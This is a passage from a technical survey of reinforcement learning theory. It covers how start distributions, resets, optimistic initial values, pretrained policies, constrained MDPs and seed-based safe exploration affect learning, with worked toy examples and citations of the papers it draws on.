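Most practical programs use a *softmax* policy, which turns unrestricted preference scores into probabilities. Agarwal and colleagues prove that gradient ascent on such a policy eventually reaches the optimal values if every state has a positive probability of starting an episode. They leave open what happens without this condition. They don't prove a rate of convergence either, and suspect that it can be exponentially slow, because a nearly deterministic policy has a tiny gradient even when it is wrong. Adding a penalty for probabilities close to zero gives a rate like the one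 above, again with M squared.

The *natural policy gradient* avoids the problem if the agent knows the exact advantage in every state it could reach, including position 20. It rescales each update so that the state weights cancel, and it then needs at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) updates whatever the start distribution, which is 4,000 for the corridor with ε = 0.05. But an agent that starts at the entrance has almost no data from position 20 to estimate the advantage there. When Agarwal and colleagues allow for estimation error, coverage matters again. In their simplest bound for that case, M multiplies the error that remains when the agent's formula for the advantages cannot fit them exactly.

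### The price: a different objective

Training on J_μ instead of J_ρ introduces bias because it changes the objective. With a tabular policy, this does no harm in the end, because the policy that is best from every state maximises both objectives. Tavakoli, Levdik and colleagues (2018) add in *Exploring Restart Distributions* that extra start states can help with the real task. A policy is optimal from the real start states only if it is also optimal from every state it goes on to reach, and the extra episodes give the agent practice in those states.

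With function approximation, the start distribution influences which states the agent does worse in so that it can do better in others. Kakade and Langford warned that the best policy in a restricted class for the training start distribution μ may do badly on the real task.

Suppose the corridor simulator also contains 30 side rooms that the agent can never reach from the entrance. In a side room, quitting gives a reward of 1 and advancing ends the episode with no reward. Suppose also that the policy cannot distinguish rooms from corridor positions, so it must advance with the same probability p everywhere. If training starts are uniform over all 50 places, always advancing succeeds in 40% of episodes and always quitting succeeds in 60%. Values of p in between do worse than always quitting. Training therefore favours a policy that never succeeds from the entrance, although another policy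 in the same class always does. This happens even though the mismatch coefficient is only 5. The theorem behind the coefficient does not apply here, because it assumes a tabular policy, which can set a separate probability for each state.

Tavakoli and colleagues suggest reducing this bias by including the task's own start states in training, or by using a network large enough for the problem. They concede that nobody can guarantee a network is large enough, and that some bias may be worth accepting when the agent would otherwise learn nothing useful.

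Keeping the real start states corrects the objective in the corridor. If half the episodes start at the entrance and the other half start uniformly over the 50 places, always advancing succeeds in 70% of episodes and always quitting in 30%. But gradient ascent from p = 1/2 still moves towards quitting. At p = 1/2 the agent almost never succeeds from the entrance, so nearly all of the gradient comes from the other half of the episodes, where the side rooms dominate. A larger share of real starts would barely change this, but leaving out the side rooms would solve the problem. When a task also has a limit on expected cost, changing the start distribution can change which policies are acceptable as well as which is best.

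### Updates with the wrong state weights

Many implementations weight states incorrectly even when the start states are right. In the exact gradient, a visit at time t has weight γᵗ. PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, typically stores visited states and samples from them uniformly, which drops this factor and gives later states too much weight.

In *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked whether this error in the update direction leads to a wrong limit. They assumed that every state can start an episode and that there is no sampling noise. Under these assumptions, the value of a tabular policy still converges to the optimum for any constant step size. The wrong weights change how fast the policy moves in each state, but all actions in a state share the same weight, so the better actions still gain probability.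 The failure of exploring starts in the three-state ring depended on unequal update rates between actions in the same state.

The wrong weights can even speed up learning. For softmax tables with a single best action in each state, Wang and colleagues show that the shortfall eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates. The ratio between the shortfalls with wrong and right weights approaches

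average over s of d*_γ(s) / d*(s)

where d*_γ and d* are the discounted and undiscounted visitation distributions of the optimal policy, each scaled to sum to one over the states where the agent still has a choice. The wrong weights win in the long run if this is below 1. In the corridor with uniform starts and γ = 0.9 it is about 1.16, so they leave a shortfall 16% larger.

The guarantee is weaker when states share parameters, as they do in a neural network. Wang and colleagues prove that the error in the update direction is at most proportional to 1 − γ. They also prove that the squared length of the true gradient repeatedly falls to order (1 − γ)², but they do not prove that the gradient goes to zero. As in the long chain, a small gradient does not imply a good policy.

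In tests with neural networks on two grid tasks and a swinging two-link arm, the results of training with the wrong and the corrected weights generally became more alike as γ approached 1. At lower values of γ, learning was sometimes faster with the wrong weights, although on one of the grids performance improved sooner with the corrected weights in some settings.

### What resets can provably add

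A restart distribution can put the agent in states it has never seen, whereas a *local simulator* can reset it only to states it has already visited. Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2024) proved in *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* that even this limited access makes some problems learnable that had no known efficient method.

The SimGolf algorithm learns values instead of using a policy gradient. It starts with a set of candidate Q functions, one of which is correct. It repeatedly follows the most optimistic remaining candidate, then discards any candidates inconsistent with what happened. A correct Q value equals the average, over possible next states, of the reward plus the best Q value available there.

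Without resets, randomness makes this check unreliable. Suppose an action gives no immediate reward and leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 1. The correct value of the action is 0.5, but its squared difference from any single outcome is 0.25. If another action always leads to a state worth 1 and a candidate wrongly values it at 0.5, the squared difference is also 0.25, so the check cannot distinguish the right value from the wrong one. With resets, the agent can repeat the same action from the same state many times and average the outcomes before squaring. The squared difference then falls towards zero for the right value and stays at 0.25 for the wrong one.

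SimGolf needs a number of episodes that grows roughly as

H⁵ C² log |𝒬| / ε⁴

where H is the length of an episode and |𝒬| is the number of candidates. C, the *coverability coefficient*, is like a mismatch coefficient for the best possible restart distribution, measured against every policy and not only the optimal one. The algorithm does not have to know that distribution. The number of states does not appear directly, so the result covers problems with huge observation spaces. One example is a robot whose camera also records passing traffic that has nothing to do with its task.

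Earlier methods needed stronger assumptions about the candidates. Mhammedi and colleagues conjecture that no method without resets can match their result under the same assumptions. SimGolf takes too much computation to run in practice, while their second algorithm, RVFS, is efficient but needs stronger assumptions. *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles* (2025) proves a computational advantage for resets in problems where a few hidden states generate many more observations. The authors believe it is the first proof of its kind.

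Resets help less with methods that search directly for the best policy in a given class, without a set of candidate value functions. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari, 2025) shows that a local simulator alone is not enough for efficient learning in general, even if the class contains an optimal policy. A restart distribution with good coverage is not enough either if the class may lack an optimal policy.

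They also show that conservative policy iteration can fail when the policy class contains an optimal policy but not the intermediate policies needed to reach it. Kakade and Langford had avoided this difficulty by assuming a procedure that can always find a nearly greedy policy. Whether another algorithm could succeed in that case, with a good restart distribution and an optimal policy in the class, remains open. With both kinds of reset, an agent can learn efficiently in problems with few hidden states, under a somewhat stronger coverage condition, even if the class contains no optimal policy.

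Some systems could use resets with very little extra work. For a language model, the state is the text so far, so a reset only means feeding in part of an earlier answer, as *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) points out. Yet *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators* (2026) observes that PPO and similar algorithms do not reset simulators to chosen states, even when they run many copies in parallel.

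### Building a restart distribution from one start state

If the agent can only ever restart from one fixed state, it has to reach the others by its own actions. Miani, Parton and Romito (2021), in *Curious Explorer*, construct a restart distribution in this way. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Run the current exploration policy, stopping with probability 1 − γ at each step. The state where it stops is a random draw from the policy's visitation distribution, so the agent can continue from there as if it had been reset to that state.
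2. List the states whose total visitation so far is below a threshold.
3. Ignore the real reward. Give a reward of 1 in the listed states and 0 everywhere else.
4. Train a new exploration policy on this reward, with half of the episodes starting from the original state and half from the states reached in step 1.

In the corridor, the initial random policy gets past position 5 in only about one episode in 32. Later policies can start from the positions that earlier ones reached, so each round can get further along the corridor. The agent still has to walk to each of these start states, and it needs a way to return to the entrance at any time.

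Miani and colleagues prove that the states still on the list do not matter much. With a constant threshold β, the share of its discounted time that any policy, including the optimal one, can spend in those states after N rounds is at most

(2/N) (Σ εₙ + β|S| + e)

where εₙ is the training error in round n and e is a property of the problem that never exceeds |S|. The last two terms shrink as N grows, which leaves about twice the average training error.

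The agent can then learn the real task with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, starting from the new distribution. The error bound contains M² and shrinks with the sixth root of the number of episodes, so halving it takes roughly 64 times as many episodes. Miani and colleagues know that M is finite for the distribution they build, but have no explicit bound on it. The same kind of coefficient affects the training errors εₙ if the exploration policies are also trained with REINFORCE. The method removes the need to assume coverage, but its guarantee can't be used to calculate how many episodes a given problem will take.

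They tested the constructed restart distribution on the chain from Agarwal and colleagues and on a "combination lock", in which two of the four actions lead to a path with no reward and no way back. At depth 5 it made no visible difference. At depth 20, where a random policy opens the lock about once in two million episodes, it greatly improved TRPO, a relative of the natural policy gradient. REINFORCE, the method with the convergence proof, earned no reward at that depth on either problem, with or without the restart distribution.

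## Proofs and tests on initial values and initial policies

Start states determine where the agent practises, and its initial values or policy affect what it tries there. High initial values make a greedy agent try every action, while low ones can make it stick with the first action that gives any reward.

### A choice between two rewards

*Optimistic Exploration Even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (Rashid, Peng and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with one state and two actions. Going left gives a reward of 0.1 and going right gives 1. The agent always takes the action with the higher estimate, and both estimates start at 0, so it chooses its first action at random. If it goes left, that estimate rises above 0 while the other stays at 0, and the agent goes left forever. Half of such agents therefore get a tenth of the reward they could have had.

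Zero is a *pessimistic* initial value here, because no return can be lower. Suppose instead that both estimates start at 2, each action ends the episode and the step size is 0.5. Going left once lowers the estimate for left to 1.05. The estimate for right is still 2, so the agent goes right five times, until that estimate has dropped to 1.03. It then goes left once more, which lowers the estimate for left to 0.575. After that it always goes right, because the estimate for right can never fall below 1.

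### How long the starting value lasts

Q-learning is slower to lose its starting values than a plain average of rewards, because it also learns from its own estimates. Take an action that always gives a reward r and returns the agent to the same state, where it has no other choice. With step size α, the update is

Q ← (1 − α) Q + α (r + γQ)

and each update multiplies the error in Q by 1 − α(1 − γ). With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 this factor is 0.99, compared with 0.9 for a plain average of rewards. The table gives the share of the starting error that remains when γ = 0.9.

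| Step size at update n | After 10 updates | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|:--|--:|--:|--:|
| 0.1 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1/n^0.6 | 63% | 25% | 2.3% |
| 1/n | 74% | 59% | 47% |

With a step size of 1/n, the first update replaces the old estimate completely, but the new estimate still has 90% of the old error. The step sizes then shrink so quickly that nearly a quarter of the original error remains after a million updates. This loop is an extreme case because the estimate is updated only from itself. In short episodes, the rewards at the end correct the estimates much sooner.

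### A proof for very high starting values

Even-Dar and Mansour, in *Convergence of Optimistic and Incremental Q-Learning*, proved that a purely greedy agent can learn a near-optimal policy if its starting values are high enough. They assume rewards between 0 and R_max, so no return can exceed V_max = R_max/(1 − γ). Every estimate starts at

Q₀ = V_max / [(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − α_T)]

The denominator is the weight that the starting value still has after T updates. The starting value alone therefore contributes at least V_max to the estimate during those updates, and the rewards cannot bring the estimate below V_max because none are negative. Once the estimate for one action drops below V_max, the agent prefers any action it has updated T times or fewer. The proof sets T high enough for the randomness in rewards and next states to average out.

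With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's policy is eventually within (ε + Δ)/(1 − γ) of optimal. Here ε is the error the designer allowed for when choosing T, and Δ is any positive constant. The theorem does not bound how long this takes.

High initial estimates can take extremely long to come down. With step sizes of 1/(n + 1), the denominator is 1/(T + 1), so T = 1,000 and V_max = 10 give a starting value of 10,010. In the loop above, with a reward of 1, lowering that estimate to 20, still twice the true value, takes more than 10³⁰ updates. While the estimates are in the thousands, a reward of 1 barely affects them, so an agent with two actions would try the good and the bad one almost equally often. With step sizes of 1/n, no starting value is high enough, because the first step size is 1, which makes the denominator zero.

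Optimistic values also encourage exploration only once. Even-Dar and Mansour's second algorithm keeps encouraging it by adding a bonus to each action. The bonus grows whenever the agent chooses a different action and returns to zero when the agent takes that one. They proved that this agent's policy becomes optimal in the limit, not just near-optimal.

*The many faces of optimism* (Szita and Lőrincz, 2008) avoids the slow correction by putting the optimism in a learned model of the environment. For each state-action pair, the model begins with one imaginary visit that leads to a "Garden of Eden" state with a very high reward. After n real visits, the imaginary one has weight 1/(n + 1). The agent keeps the values of imaginary and real rewards separate, so it can stop exploring at any time by ignoring the imaginary part. In a 50-by-50 maze with two decoy goals, all 20 runs came within 0.2%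 of the best policy, after about 31,000 steps. An agent that moved at random 40% of the time did so in only four of 20 runs, and those took about 68,000 steps.

### How much optimism is too much

Proofs often require more optimistic initial values than the agent needs. RandomizedQ, a recent Q-learning method with a performance guarantee, starts its estimates at 2(H − h + 1), where H is the length of an episode and h is the current step. Rewards are at most 1 per step, so this is twice the most reward the agent could still collect. In *ReversedQ*, Miskala-Dinç and Prins (2026) halved the starting value and changed nothing else in the algorithm. The estimates were still optimistic, but they no longer exceeded the maximum possible reward.

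Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an optimal policy gets 100. The average score over training rose from 9.5 to 47.4 on a combination-lock task and from 21.8 to 47.0 on a chain of 20 states. The gain may not come only from the start of training, because the code also uses the starting value to cap later estimates, and RandomizedQ periodically resets some of its estimates to that value. Miskala-Dinç and Prins have not yet proved that the original guarantee still holds after the change.

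### Optimism in neural networks

When values are stored in a table, an action keeps its starting value until the agent tries it. A neural network can also start with high outputs everywhere, for instance if the designer raises the constant that its last layer adds, but each update also changes the values of untried actions. Rashid and colleagues started ten networks with high outputs and trained them all on the same few data points. Away from those points, the networks' predictions differed widely, and many were no longer high.

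Their solution is to let the network start low and keep the optimism outside it:

Q⁺(s, a) = Q(s, a) + C / (N(s, a) + 1)^M

Here N counts how often the agent has taken action a in state s. C sets the size of the bonus, and M sets how fast it fades. In the two-action example with C = 2 and M = 1, both actions start at 2. After one step to the left, that action scores at most 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, so the agent goes right next.

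The agent uses Q⁺ both to choose actions and to value the next state when it updates Q. The second use leads it to return to states where it has not yet tried every action. For the tabular version, which also adds a small bonus to the rewards, Rashid and colleagues proved that, with M at least 1, the total reward lost during learning grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so the average loss per step goes to zero. If the agent doesn't choose actions optimistically, the total loss can grow in proportion to the number of steps, even on simple problems.

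A neural-network version of the method found the goal in a maze with a single reward, while standard exploration methods and networks with raised outputs did not. In one comparison, changing only how the agent chose its actions determined whether it found the goal. Raising the outputs helped a lot on a simpler chain task. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the new method reliably explored 12 rooms, more than any alternative, but this result comes from four runs.

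The method needs counts, which are hard to keep when the state is an image that rarely repeats exactly. Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026), in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, replace the counts with prediction errors. They create several random networks f and treat each as the correct Q function for an invented reward, f(s, a) − γf(s′, a′). In the discounted sum of these rewards over an episode, every term except f(s, a) cancels, so f is the correct Q function. For each f, a second network learns to predict it by bootstrapping. Because f is known, the agent can measure the second network's error exactly, and it uses the largest error across the set as its bonus.

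This error is usually large for an action the agent has never taken. A more common approach adds a bonus to the reward after each visit, which encourages the agent to return to places it has already been but not to visit new ones. The new method did better than two such approaches on several classic exploration tasks. But nobody has proved that the errors shrink to zero for general neural networks.

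High starting values can still work with function approximation if each update affects few entries. In *Optimistic Temporal Difference Learning for 2048*, Guei, Chen and Wu (2021) estimate the value of a board in the tile-merging game 2048 by adding up entries from lookup tables, one for each pattern of tiles. An update changes only the entries for patterns on the current board, so the agent still favours patterns it has not seen. Starting all entries high clearly improved learning, whereas random exploration had not helped earlier researchers in this game.

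### When low values work better

In *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024) found that their agent did better with Q values that started at −10 than with optimistic ones. They tested it on small grids with a small coin worth 0.1 and a large one worth 1. In most versions, the agent could see some rewards only by chance or by accepting a penalty, and it guessed the rest. They suggest that high starting values worsened the overestimates from these guesses.

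Their agent could start with low Q values because those values did not guide its exploration. Occasionally it headed for the state-action pair it had tried least, using separate estimates of how to get there, and those estimates started high. Four other agents, which explored with occasional random moves, did significantly worse with initial Q values of −10 and usually settled for the small coin.

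Hidden rewards can also directly cause optimism to fail. Suppose the small coin is nearby, the large one is far away, and the agent can see what a coin is worth only after pressing a button that carries a penalty. An optimistic agent takes the nearer coin and sees nothing to lower its estimate, so it takes the same coin next time. The same kind of agent learned the best policy efficiently when every reward was visible and the grid had no randomness.

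### Early luck and random seeds

The agent that started at zero in the two-action example lost most of its reward through one unlucky choice. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same problem in an agent that receives extra rewards as guidance. The guidance came from the optimal value function, so it was as good as it could be. It gave the best action in each state a value of 0 and every other action a negative value. The agent did not converge within 100,000 steps, whether all its estimates started at −1 or at 1. With a start of −1, a mediocre action that the agent happens to try early can end up with the highest estimate, and the agent then keeps choosing it until a random move reveals a better one. With a start of 1, the agent has to try every action, perhaps several times.

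Luck also makes results harder to interpret. Researchers usually repeat an experiment with different *random seeds*, the numbers that fix a program's random choices. Miskala-Dinç and Prins used 20 seeds for the combination lock. In this task, a wrong move can't be undone for the rest of the episode, and a smaller prize can distract the agent from a larger one. With the lower starting value, the average score was 47.4, with a 95% confidence interval of about 17 points either way. That implies a standard deviation of more than 30 points between runs, so even a handful of runs could easily mislead. When they also changed the order and timing of the updates, the interval narrowed to less than one point.

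### Adding a fatal action

Suppose the two-action example has a third action, which gives a reward of −10 and destroys the agent. If all estimates start at 2, the agent is certain to take this action, because 2 is higher than any estimate based on real rewards. If they start at 0, it has a one in three chance of taking the fatal action first. Otherwise, its first action earns a positive reward and it never tries another, so the pessimistic agent is safer only because it stops exploring.

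In a simulator, the optimistic agent with a step size of 0.1 loses one episode to the fatal action if its estimates start at 2 and ten if they start at 20. Taking the action once would destroy a physical machine. Even-Dar and Mansour's proof excludes such actions by assuming that the agent can reach every state from every other. Bonuses for rarely tried actions do not help, because they make the fatal action more attractive the longer the agent avoids it.

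A designer who knows which action is fatal can start that action's estimate at −10 and the others at 2. A greedy agent then finds the better reward without trying the fatal action. In the six-cell grid, this means changing two of the sixteen entries. An agent that also makes random moves could still fall into the pit.

### Knowledge from demonstrations and earlier tasks

An agent that explores randomly can learn that a state is harmful only by reaching it. García and Fernández (2015) conclude in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* that an agent in a high-risk environment cannot avoid all harm without some external knowledge. One way to supply this knowledge is through the agent's initial values or initial policy.

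Several methods begin with a human or a simple controller performing the task. Driessens and Džeroski used recorded demonstrations to build a partial Q function, which then guided the agent's exploration. Song and colleagues chose initial Q values for grid worlds and greatly reduced collisions with obstacles. Martín H. and Lope won a 2009 helicopter-hovering competition with an evolutionary method that started from copies of error-free teacher policies and allowed only slight changes to them. Taylor and colleagues converted a Q function from an earlier task for use in a new one, using a translation they wrote by hand.

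Starting with prior knowledge often reduces accidents, but García and Fernández do not consider it sufficient for safety. The agent keeps exploring and can reach states that no demonstration covered. Using knowledge from an earlier task also requires learning that task safely first. Prior knowledge is easy to enter in a table of values, but difficult and sometimes impossible to put into a more complex representation.

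Incomplete knowledge can also keep the agent from finding the best action. If the teacher in the two-action example only went left, the estimates start at 0.1 for left and 0 for right, so a greedy agent never discovers the better reward for going right. Wrong knowledge can be worse. If the third action was harmless and earned 1.5 in an earlier task but is fatal in the current one, an agent that inherits this value takes that action first.

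### Pretrained policies without matching values

A designer may have a good policy from demonstrations but no estimates of its value. This causes trouble for *actor-critic* methods, which train a policy (the actor) with the help of a value function (the critic). After each move, the method computes

r + γV(s′) − V(s)

and makes the move more likely if the result is positive and less likely if it is negative.

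The grid policy that goes up, right, right and down from A has true values of 7.29 at A and 8.1 at B. Going up from A therefore gives 0.9 × 8.1 − 7.29 = 0, and the policy stays as it is. Suppose the same policy starts with an untrained critic that values A at 5 and every other cell at 0. Going up from A then gives −5, so the method makes the correct move less likely. Bumping into the left-hand wall gives 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5, which looks better. The critic improves with training, but by then the policy may have lost some of its correct behaviour, including avoiding the pit.

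The designer can prevent this by keeping the policy fixed until the critic has learned its values. The designer can also derive the values from the demonstrations, as Maire did in work that García and Fernández describe. In *jump-start* methods, the old policy controls the first part of each episode and so supplies start states for a new policy.

A pretrained policy can also be so confident that its mistakes are hard to correct. If a softmax policy goes left 99.9% of the time in the two-action example, the gradient that would shift it towards going right is about 250 times smaller than for a policy that chooses each action half the time. Pretraining that leaves some probability on other actions makes mistakes easier to correct, but also leaves some chance of taking a fatal action.

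## Proofs on safety constraints and exploration from known-safe states

Exploring starts and optimistic initial values both lead an agent to try fatal actions unless the designer removes those actions first. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) deals with harm through a separate limit. Without a constraint, one policy is best from every state, but a limit on expected harm can make the best policy depend on where episodes begin. Limiting harm at every step removes this dependence, but the agent then needs some states that it already knows to be safe.

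### A best policy that depends on the start

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give a minimal example in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*. It has two states, Left and Right. In Left, the agent can stay, for a reward and safety score of 0, or move to Right, for a reward of 1 and a safety score of −1. In Right, every action keeps the agent there and gives a reward and safety score of 1. The constraint requires the expected discounted sum of safety scores to be at least 0.

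Without the constraint, the agent should always move to Right. To see what the constraint does, set the discount factor γ to 0, so that only the first step counts. If a share ρ of episodes starts in Left and the agent stays there with probability p, then

expected reward = ρ(1 − p) + (1 − ρ)

expected safety score = −ρ(1 − p) + (1 − ρ)

The agent should move as often as the second line allows. When ρ is at least 1/2, this gives p = (2ρ − 1)/ρ.

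| Episodes starting in Left | Best probability of moving to Right |
|:--|--:|
| 50% | 100% |
| 75% | 33% |
| 90% | 11% |
| 100% | 0% |

Left itself is the same in all four rows. Episodes that start in Right build up surplus safety score, and because the score is averaged, the agent can use that surplus in Left.

The effect can also occur when γ is above 0. With γ = 1/4 and seven episodes in nine starting in Left, the best policy moves exactly half the time. If γ is 1/2 or more, the later scores in Right make up for the −1, and always moving is best from every start. So a CMDP can have a single best policy for all starts, but it isn't guaranteed to have one.

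The best policy in the 75% row has to be random, so a fixed penalty cannot produce it. Suppose the designer adds λ times the safety score to the reward, so that moving is worth 1 − λ and staying is worth 0. The agent always moves if λ is below 1 and never moves if it is above 1. At exactly 1 the actions tie, and moving one time in three scores no better than any other policy. Lagrangian training instead adjusts the penalty as the agent learns.

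### Haviv's objection

In an unconstrained problem, a policy that is optimal from the start is also optimal from every state it later reaches (Bellman's principle). Haviv (1996) used an example to argue that the principle can fail under constraints. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011) reproduce and answer that example in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*.

The agent starts at a state x. Half the time it enters region 1, where it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states whatever it does. Otherwise it reaches a state y and has to choose:

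- Action a leads to region 2, which pays $10 per step.
- Action b leads to region 3, which pays $20 per step, with 10% of the time in bad states.

The expected share of time in bad states must not exceed 12.5%. If the agent starts at x, choosing action b would give an expected share of (20% + 10%)/2 = 15%, so it has to choose a. An agent that starts at y can choose b, because 10% is within the limit. Haviv found this unreasonable. An agent that reaches y from x knows it has avoided region 1, yet the bad time it might have spent there still rules out the better action.

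Chong and colleagues reply that the policy is still optimal at y, but for a problem with a different limit. Region 1 uses up 20% in half of the episodes, so the limit z for the other half satisfies

0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × z = 12.5%

which gives z = 5%. Only action a meets this residual limit. They prove that, under standard optimality conditions, a similar adjustment works for any state the policy can reach. The residual limit is not the same as the remaining budget in the result by Wachi and colleagues, which falls only when the agent itself incurs a cost. Here the limit at y depends on episodes that never reach y.

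Chong and colleagues suspect their answer would not satisfy Haviv, and they give an example that supports him. A person may win the lottery, and the expected share of time spent broke must stay under 30%. The chance of winning is 1%, and a careful person who does not win is broke 20% of the time. If winners squander everything and are broke all the time, the average is 0.99 × 20% + 0.01 × 100% = 20.8%, which is still under the limit. The constraint therefore places no limit on winners, because there are so few of them.

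Haviv preferred a limit that holds in every run, not just on average. In his example, no policy can meet such a limit from x, because region 1 breaks it whatever the agent does. Chong and colleagues suggest limiting only what a decision can affect. With a limit of 12.5% in regions 2 and 3 and no limit in region 1, action b is best from both x and y, and the overall average rises to 15%.

Which version is right depends on what the limit is for. If a hundred robots share a repair budget, damage to the robots in region 1 leaves less money to repair the others, so 5% is a sensible limit at y. If the limit protects the people around each robot, good luck elsewhere doesn't justify exposing them to more danger.

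### When the start distribution changes

Whether a policy meets a limit on expected cost also depends on the start distribution. Suppose a policy incurs a cost of 0 from 90% of starts and 10 from the remaining 10%. Its expected cost is 1, which meets a limit of 1. If training draws the high-cost starts half the time, the expected cost rises to 5 and the policy fails. The agent may then learn to be more cautious than the task requires, or find no acceptable policy.

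The opposite error, drawing costly starts too rarely in training, is more dangerous. If training draws them only 1% of the time, a policy that incurs a cost of 100 from those starts still meets the limit, but its expected cost on the real task is 10.

A designer who restarts episodes near violations can correct the cost estimate by weighting each episode by the real probability of its start state divided by the probability used in training. If training draws the costly starts half the time, each of those episodes gets a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and the estimated cost is 0.5 × 0.2 × 10 = 1 again. This correction requires knowing the real start probabilities and training on every kind of start that occurs in the task.

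Tercan and Ozay (2025) ask in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* how much the best achievable value changes when the starts change. Solving a CMDP exactly also yields a price λ for the constraint and a number W(s) for each start state. For a new start distribution β₁, they prove that

V*(β₁) ≤ Σ β₁(s) W(s) − λτ

where V* is the best value that any policy within the limit can achieve and τ is the minimum safety score. The prices come from a minimisation problem. Changing the start distribution changes what that problem minimises but not which prices it allows, so the old prices still give a valid upper bound.

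In the example with Left and Right, solving for 75% Left starts gives λ = 1, W = 0 for Left and W = 2 for Right. With τ = 0, the bound for a new share ρ of Left starts is 2(1 − ρ). This equals the best value whenever ρ is at least 1/2, but if every episode starts in Right, the bound is 2 and the best value is 1.

The bound helps decide whether to solve the problem again. The value and cost of an existing policy under new starts are simple weighted averages, and the gap between its value and the bound is the most that a new policy could gain. Tercan and Ozay tested the bound on 100 random problems with 100 states each. Even for the largest changes in the starts, it was typically about 0.3% above the true value. A second bound, based on the size of the change, was about 9% too high, but its method also gives a lower bound. A third was about 61% too high and required solving the problem once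 for every start state.

They also tested a pendulum that can swing down into water, with limits on the expected time under water and on energy use. They found the best policy for starts near the top, for starts near the bottom and for uniform starts. Then they drew 100 random start distributions and counted how often each policy met both limits and came within 0.01 of the best value. The policy for uniform starts did so 51% of the time, the one for top starts 33% and the one for bottom starts 1%. Estimating these rates from the bound gave 51%, 26% and 1%, and took 0.03 seconds instead of 16 minutes.

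The policy for starts near the top usually failed by using too much torque. A pendulum that starts there rarely needs much torque, so the policy can use a lot in other states with little effect on the average. The lottery example has the same flaw. The other two policies met the limits under more start distributions, but sometimes used less torque than they could have.

### Safety at every step

A constraint that must hold at every step avoids Haviv's problem because it involves no average. A policy that satisfies the constraint from one state also satisfies it from every state the policy can reach. The start state still matters, only because some starts are safe and others are not.

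Moldovan and Abbeel proposed in 2012 that an exploring agent should only use policies that keep it able to return to its starting state with a high enough probability. This rules out actions that would destroy the agent and actions that would leave it stuck in an otherwise safe state.

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause combined the return requirement with gradual expansion in *Safe exploration in finite Markov decision processes with Gaussian processes* (2016). Their agent knows where each move leads but not which states are safe. In each state s it can take a noisy reading of a safety value g(s), such as how level the ground is, and the state is safe if g(s) is at least h. The method relies on three things:

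- **A seed.** The designer supplies a set of states that are known to be safe, and the agent starts there.
- **Smoothness.** The safety value changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the designer knows L.
- **Confidence bounds.** A statistical model, called a Gaussian process, turns the readings into a range for g(s) that contains the true value with high probability.

The agent then repeats the following steps:

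1. Take the lower end l(s′) of the range for each state s′ in the current safe set. Mark a new state s as safe if l(s′) − L × distance(s, s′) ≥ h for at least one s′.
2. Discard any new state that the agent cannot enter from the current safe set.
3. Discard any new state from which it cannot get back to that set through states marked as safe.
4. Travel through the safe set to a state on its edge where the range is still wide, and take another reading.

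With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never enters an unsafe state. After a finite number of readings, it has also found every state it can safely reach and return from, up to a tolerance for measurement error.

The safety half of this guarantee has a short proof, which Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) also use for a later version of the method in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*. The seed is safe by assumption. If every state in the current set is safe and the ranges are correct, then any state s added in step 1 satisfies

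g(s) ≥ g(s′) − L × distance(s, s′) ≥ l(s′) − L × distance(s, s′) ≥ h

so the enlarged set is safe too. The probability δ covers the whole run. With δ = 0.05, there is at most a 5% chance that any of the ranges is ever wrong.

### What the seed leaves out

A row of eight cells shows how the seed limits what the agent can find. The agent can move one cell left or right, its readings are exact, h is 0 and L is 1.

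| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|:--|:-:|:-:|:-:|:-:|:-:|:-:|:-:|:-:|
| Safety value | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose the seed is cell 1. The agent reads 2 there, so cell 2 is at least 1 and cell 3 is at least 0, and both are safe. In cell 3 it reads 1, so cell 4 is also safe. In cell 4 it reads 0, so cell 5 could be as low as −1, and the agent stops. It never finds cells 6, 7 and 8, although all three are safe. If the seed is cell 8, the agent finds those three but never cells 1 to 4.

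More readings do not help, because the only route crosses an unsafe cell. Yang and colleagues make the same point about disconnected safe regions. To explore the other side, the agent needs a second seed there.

The agent can also miss cells on its own side. If its ranges are never narrower than 0.5 either way, it stops at cell 3, because a lower bound of 0.5 there is not enough to show that cell 4 is safe. It would leave out a hollow next to cell 2 that had a safety value of 1 but sides too steep to climb. The hollow would pass step 1, but the agent could not return from it.

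The result is also sensitive to L. If the designer sets L to 2, the agent stops at cell 3, and with L = 3 it never leaves cell 1. With L = 0.5, the algorithm classifies cells 2 to 5 as safe after the first reading, since 2 − 0.5 × 4 = 0, and the agent then drives into cell 5. Its readings in cells 2 and 3 differ by 1, which contradicts L = 0.5, but the algorithm does not check for this.

### Faster updates

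The time needed to update a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of readings, which is a problem for a planetary rover with little computing power. Murali and colleagues instead estimate the safety value of each state from a weighted average of the readings within a distance λ. They keep three running sums per state, and a new reading changes the sums only for states within that distance, so the time per update does not grow with the amount of data.

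The margin of error has two parts:

margin = Lλ + a noise term that shrinks roughly as 1/√N

where N is the number of nearby readings. The first part is a bias in the sense of a wrong limit, because an average over neighbouring states can be off by up to Lλ however many readings the agent takes. The margin includes this bias, so it makes the agent more cautious without making it less safe.

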